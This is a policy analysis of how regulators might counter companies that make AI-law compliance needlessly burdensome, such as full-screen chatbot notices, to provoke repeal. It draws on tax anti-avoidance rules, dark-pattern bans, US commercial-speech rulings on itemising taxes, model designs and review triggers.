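Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the tax authority cancel a tax saving even if the taxpayer obeyed every specific rule. The authority identifies an arrangement and the tax it saved, then decides whether saving tax was a main purpose, based on the facts rather than the taxpayer's stated intentions. In Australia, saving tax must have been the "dominant" purpose. In Britain, it need only have been one of the main purposes, but the arrangement must also be one that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

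The question can be easy to answer, as one of McBarnet's examples shows. When Britain proposed charging value-added tax on domestic fuel, some institutions, including university residences, found that they could avoid the tax by selling their boilers to a separate company. The boilers stayed in the basement, and the company bought the fuel, reclaimed the tax and sold back the hot water, which was not taxed. A university doesn't need a second company to heat its residences, so the tax is the only evident reason for the sale.

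A full-screen AI notice is harder to judge because fear of a fine is a believable reason for it, and the suspected benefit, a better chance of repeal, never appears in a company's accounts. Companies also learn what evidence a purpose test needs. In the 1982 *Ramsay* case, British judges remarked that a chain of transactions had "no business purpose" and was "all over by lunch". Later schemes took longer and included a business purpose, which the participants carefully recorded in the minutes. A company that wanted to annoy its users could similarly record its lawyers' concerns about fines to justify the notice.

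Who has to prove the purpose therefore matters. In Australia the taxpayer does. *The burden of proof in taxation disputes* argues that this violates procedural fairness and legal certainty, because the tax commissioner does not have to support a finding with evidence. In Britain the tax authority has to show that an arrangement is abusive. In Canada the taxpayer has to disprove the tax benefit or the avoidance purpose, and the government has to show that the arrangement abuses the law.

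Splitting the burden of proof would also suit cases of needlessly burdensome compliance. A regulator could show that a lighter design was lawful and seemed workable. The company, which has the test results and engineering cost data, would then have to explain why that design wouldn't have worked. If it failed to do so, the regulator could order a new design without deciding the company's motive.

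A fine for strategic compliance should require proof of more than an avoidable burden. In the invented example of 1,000 accused companies, 440 had imposed an avoidable burden, but 360 of those had no strategic motive. Making all 440 change their designs would help users, but fining them all as saboteurs would mostly punish companies for being cautious. It is also uncomfortable to make wanting a law repealed part of an offence, since campaigning for repeal is lawful.

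Regulators given a broad power may rarely use it. Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel, created in 1991, could override literal compliance with the rules if a company's accounts did not give a "true and fair view", and courts could make directors pay personally for correcting them. The panel announced that it would use this power against creative compliance. Ten years later, McBarnet reported that it had never done so, and that it had enforced the substance standard, FRS5, only once, against a small company. One regulator feared that "a daft judge can kill a standard", and the panel's chairman thought its powers "draconian".

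An unused power may still deter companies, and some creative accounting may have stopped because of it. But McBarnet found that aggressive practices continued, and warned that a power nobody uses soon loses its effect. *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* calls anti-abuse rules "notoriously difficult to apply" in countries with detailed tax statutes, but arguably essential to public trust in the tax system. This evidence is only modestly encouraging for an AI regulator, which would have less money and less case law than a tax authority.

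### Do bans on dark patterns cover annoyance?

Laws against dark patterns mostly avoid the problem of motive by focusing on an interface's effect. California's privacy regulations classify a design as a dark pattern mainly by whether it substantially impairs people's autonomy or choice, and treat the company's intent as only one factor. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

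But a notice can infuriate users without influencing their choices. The hypothetical full-screen notice is true and gives users only one button to press, so it hardly impairs a decision. The Digital Services Act mentions pop-ups that repeatedly request a choice users have already made, but this notice doesn't request one. An ordinary chatbot may also fall outside that law's ban, which covers services that store users' material and make it public. The AI Act also bans manipulative AI, but that ban requires significant harm.

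An interface that burdened people and also steered them would be easier to challenge. Some users couldn't get past TikTok's 2024 message to Americans without pressing the button to call Congress or restarting the app. If an online platform did that in the EU, a regulator would have a decent argument that it impaired users' ability to decide freely.

California's regulations also forbid a business to add "unnecessary burden or friction" to the process of making a privacy request, whether or not the business is steering users. This is close to a ban on needlessly burdensome compliance, and it requires no proof of a bad motive. It covers only privacy requests, just as the Digital Markets Act's ban on making rights "unduly difficult" to use covers only gatekeepers. A legislature could copy the California phrase into an AI law and apply it to notices and age checks. Like the Digital Markets Act's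 ban, though, it would be hard to apply to a product that a company never launches.

### What companies may tell their customers

In 2005 Kentucky put a 1.3% tax on telephone companies' revenue. It forbade the companies to collect the tax directly from customers or to state it separately on bills, and set a fine of $25 per customer, up to $10,000 a month. The companies could raise prices to cover the tax but couldn't explain the increase on their bills. BellSouth and AT&T sued, and in *BellSouth Tele Inc v. Farris et al, et al* (2008), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to strike down the ban on stating the tax.

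American courts protect commercial speech less than political speech, but a government that restricts truthful commercial speech must still show that the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Kentucky said it worried that customers would think they owed the tax themselves. The judges noted that companies could still say confusing things about the tax in advertisements and letters. They also thought Kentucky should have tried milder measures first, such as enforcing its consumer protection law or requiring a disclaimer. Judge Martha Craig Daughtrey, dissenting, thought that listing a tax among a customer's charges was itself misleading.

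Maryland tried a narrower ban with its 2021 tax on digital advertising. Companies could pass on the cost, but not through a separate fee, surcharge or line item. The state conceded that they could still add a footnote about the tax, or even a cover sheet complaining about it. The Fourth Circuit nevertheless struck down the ban unanimously in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Brooke Lierman* (2025), holding that "keeping out of hot water with voters" can't justify a ban on speech.

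In August 2026, after the companies had won the right to itemise the tax, a Maryland tax court struck down the tax itself and ordered refunds to Apple, Google and Peacock TV, according to ABC News' *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026). Suing was evidently a more direct way to attack the tax than making customers angry about it. The state's legislative leaders expect the litigation to continue.

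The two appeals courts' rulings do not bind federal courts in California or New York, where the companion-chatbot laws apply, but judges there would probably take them seriously. The rulings could therefore weigh against a model clause saying that an AI notice "must contain no other words". The clause would stop a company from adding "Required by California law", even though that might be true. The company could still say so elsewhere, but the Sixth Circuit gave no weight to companies' ability to do that. A state could defend the clause as part of a compulsory factual disclosure, which American courts accept more readily. A safer version would let the company add an accurate sentence, such as "California law requires this line of text".

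Limits on delays and blocked screens should be easier to defend. The judges upheld Kentucky's ban on collecting the tax directly because it regulated conduct, although they weren't sure what effect the ban still had. Similarly, a rule against notices that delay answers mainly regulates what the software does.

False or misleading attribution is a different matter, because consumer law in both the United States and the EU already covers misleading commercial claims. The judges in the Kentucky case cited the Federal Communications Commission's view that a company misleads customers if it implies that the government imposes a charge when the company itself chose to recover a cost that way. (Another court vacated the order containing that view, on other grounds.)

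| Invented statement | Could consumer law reach it? |
|---|---|
| "EU law requires this full-screen notice", when the law requires only a notice | Yes, because it is false |
| "Required by EU law", above a full-screen notice | Possibly, because users may think it covers the format |
| "Government AI fee: €2", when the company set the fee | Yes, because the government didn't impose it |
| "We raised the price by 40 cents to pay for AI Act compliance", when that is the cost | No, because it is true |
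| "This law is a mistake. Write to your representative" | No, because it is a political opinion |

EU consumer law adds a difficulty, because a misleading statement generally has to be likely to affect a decision such as whether to buy or keep a product. A regulator could argue that the false label in the first row meets this test, because someone who believes that every chatbot must show the same full-screen notice has less reason to look for another chatbot.

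A company can word such a charge carefully, as DoorDash did with its "regulatory response fee." The name gave the regulation as the reason for the fee without calling the fee a government charge. The name annoyed Seattle's council, but consumer law can do little about such wording if the company really faced the cost.

### Correcting a design quickly

Guidance works best when it comes before companies have built anything. If a regulator publishes a model notice and promises to treat anyone who uses it as compliant, a cautious company gains nothing from a more burdensome one. American financial regulators did this in 2009 with a model privacy form, and a bank that uses it correctly can't be faulted for an inadequate notice.

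In an invented example, a company's lawyers estimate a 1% chance of a €15 million fine if the company uses a single line of text and a 0.2% chance if it uses a full-screen notice. The full-screen notice reduces the expected fine from €150,000 to €30,000, so the company will choose it if it costs less than €120,000 in lost business. Once the regulator approves the single line, the full-screen notice no longer saves the company money.

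Approved designs would also make strategic compliance easier to recognise. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 accused companies are strategic. Suppose clear guidance cuts the share of innocent companies that impose an avoidable burden from 40% to 10%, while the share of strategic companies that do so stays at 80%. Then 90 innocent companies and 80 strategic ones would impose such a burden, and the chance that a company imposing one is acting strategically would rise from about 18% to 47%.

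If a company ignores the model, a regulator needs the power to order a specific design. New York did this for tipping screens by passing a law, but only after about two years. The Commission's specification decisions for Apple took six months, which would still be slow for a blocked screen. In that time, someone who loses a minute a day to notices would lose about three hours, and the company could keep collecting complaints. An AI regulator could instead issue a temporary order within, say, 30 days, after hearing the company's objections. If the ordered design failed to inform people, the company shouldn't be liable.

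Regulators that require a particular design also need to check that companies keep providing it. In 2009 Microsoft agreed to show European Windows users a screen offering rival browsers, and the European Commission made the promise binding. A Windows update left the screen out from May 2011 until July 2012, and the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013.

Publishing measurements might make some orders unnecessary. A regulator could report, for each large chatbot, how many seconds per hour its notices block use, how often it refuses a fixed set of harmless questions, and what share of adults must show an identity document. If one company's notices take 60 seconds and its rivals' take two, users have good reason to blame the company. Ofcom's report on age checks couldn't have this effect because it didn't name the companies when discussing their answers.

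A company could cut its burden score to zero by making its notice invisible, so the regulator would also have to publish how many users knew they were talking to a machine. The regulator could use ordinary methods to measure burden, since American federal agencies already have to estimate how many hours the public spends completing their forms.

### Reviews that don't reward complaints

Lawmakers often promise to review a new rule after a few years, and a badly designed review can make strategic compliance much more profitable. Suppose a law requires a review once 100,000 people complain, and a review has a one-in-five chance of ending in repeal. A company that provokes those complaints raises the chance of repeal by 20 percentage points. If repeal is worth €500 million to the company, the expected gain is €100 million, ten times the gain from the two-point effect in the earlier example.

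Petitions to the UK Parliament have a similar but weaker trigger. Parliament considers a petition for debate once it has 100,000 signatures. The petition against the Online Safety Act got more than five times as many and led to a debate, but the government didn't have to change anything.

Companies lose most of their incentive to make compliance burdensome if complaints count towards repeal only when the burden was unavoidable. If 95,000 of the 100,000 complaints are about full-screen notices that the company could have replaced with the official one-line version, only 5,000 count, and no review starts. The other 95,000 complaints are still legitimate, so they should go to the official who can order the company to change its design. A company that wants the rule repealed would have to show that it had tried the least burdensome workable design and that this still seriously burdened users.

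This test could protect a bad law. The regulator that wrote the guidance might decide that every burden was avoidable, and a volunteer who runs a hamster forum can't afford a study to prove otherwise. An independent body, such as a national audit office, could judge the evidence and collect some of it for small services. Reviewing the law on a fixed date would also help, because its flaws would be considered without anyone having to make users angry first. But a company could make its compliance more burdensome in the months before the review, so reviewers should use measurements from the whole period under review.

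### What current AI laws would need

| Tool | What exists now | What lawmakers or regulators would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on needless burdens | The Commission's guidelines ask providers to avoid disrupting the user's experience | A binding clause, with a test for whether a lighter design was workable |
| Model designs | The EU has optional icons for deepfakes and some AI-written text | An official chatbot notice that counts as compliance |
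| Ordered designs | The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows common rules for marking and labelling if the code of practice is inadequate | The same power for chatbot notices, usable even if the company has broken no rule |
| Published measurements | Companies report mainly on risks, incidents and safety measures | A duty to supply figures on notices, refusals and age checks, which the regulator publishes by company |
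| Review | The AI Act, as adopted, has the Commission evaluate the list of systems covered by Article 50 by August 2028 and every four years afterwards | A requirement to separate avoidable burdens from unavoidable ones |

The Commission could publish a model chatbot notice in its guidelines without changing the AI Act, though only legislation could make using it a guaranteed defence in court. A binding ban on needlessly burdensome compliance, or a wider power to require particular designs, would need an amendment. Amending the Act would give the companies that lobbied for a delay in 2025 another chance to ask for weaker duties.
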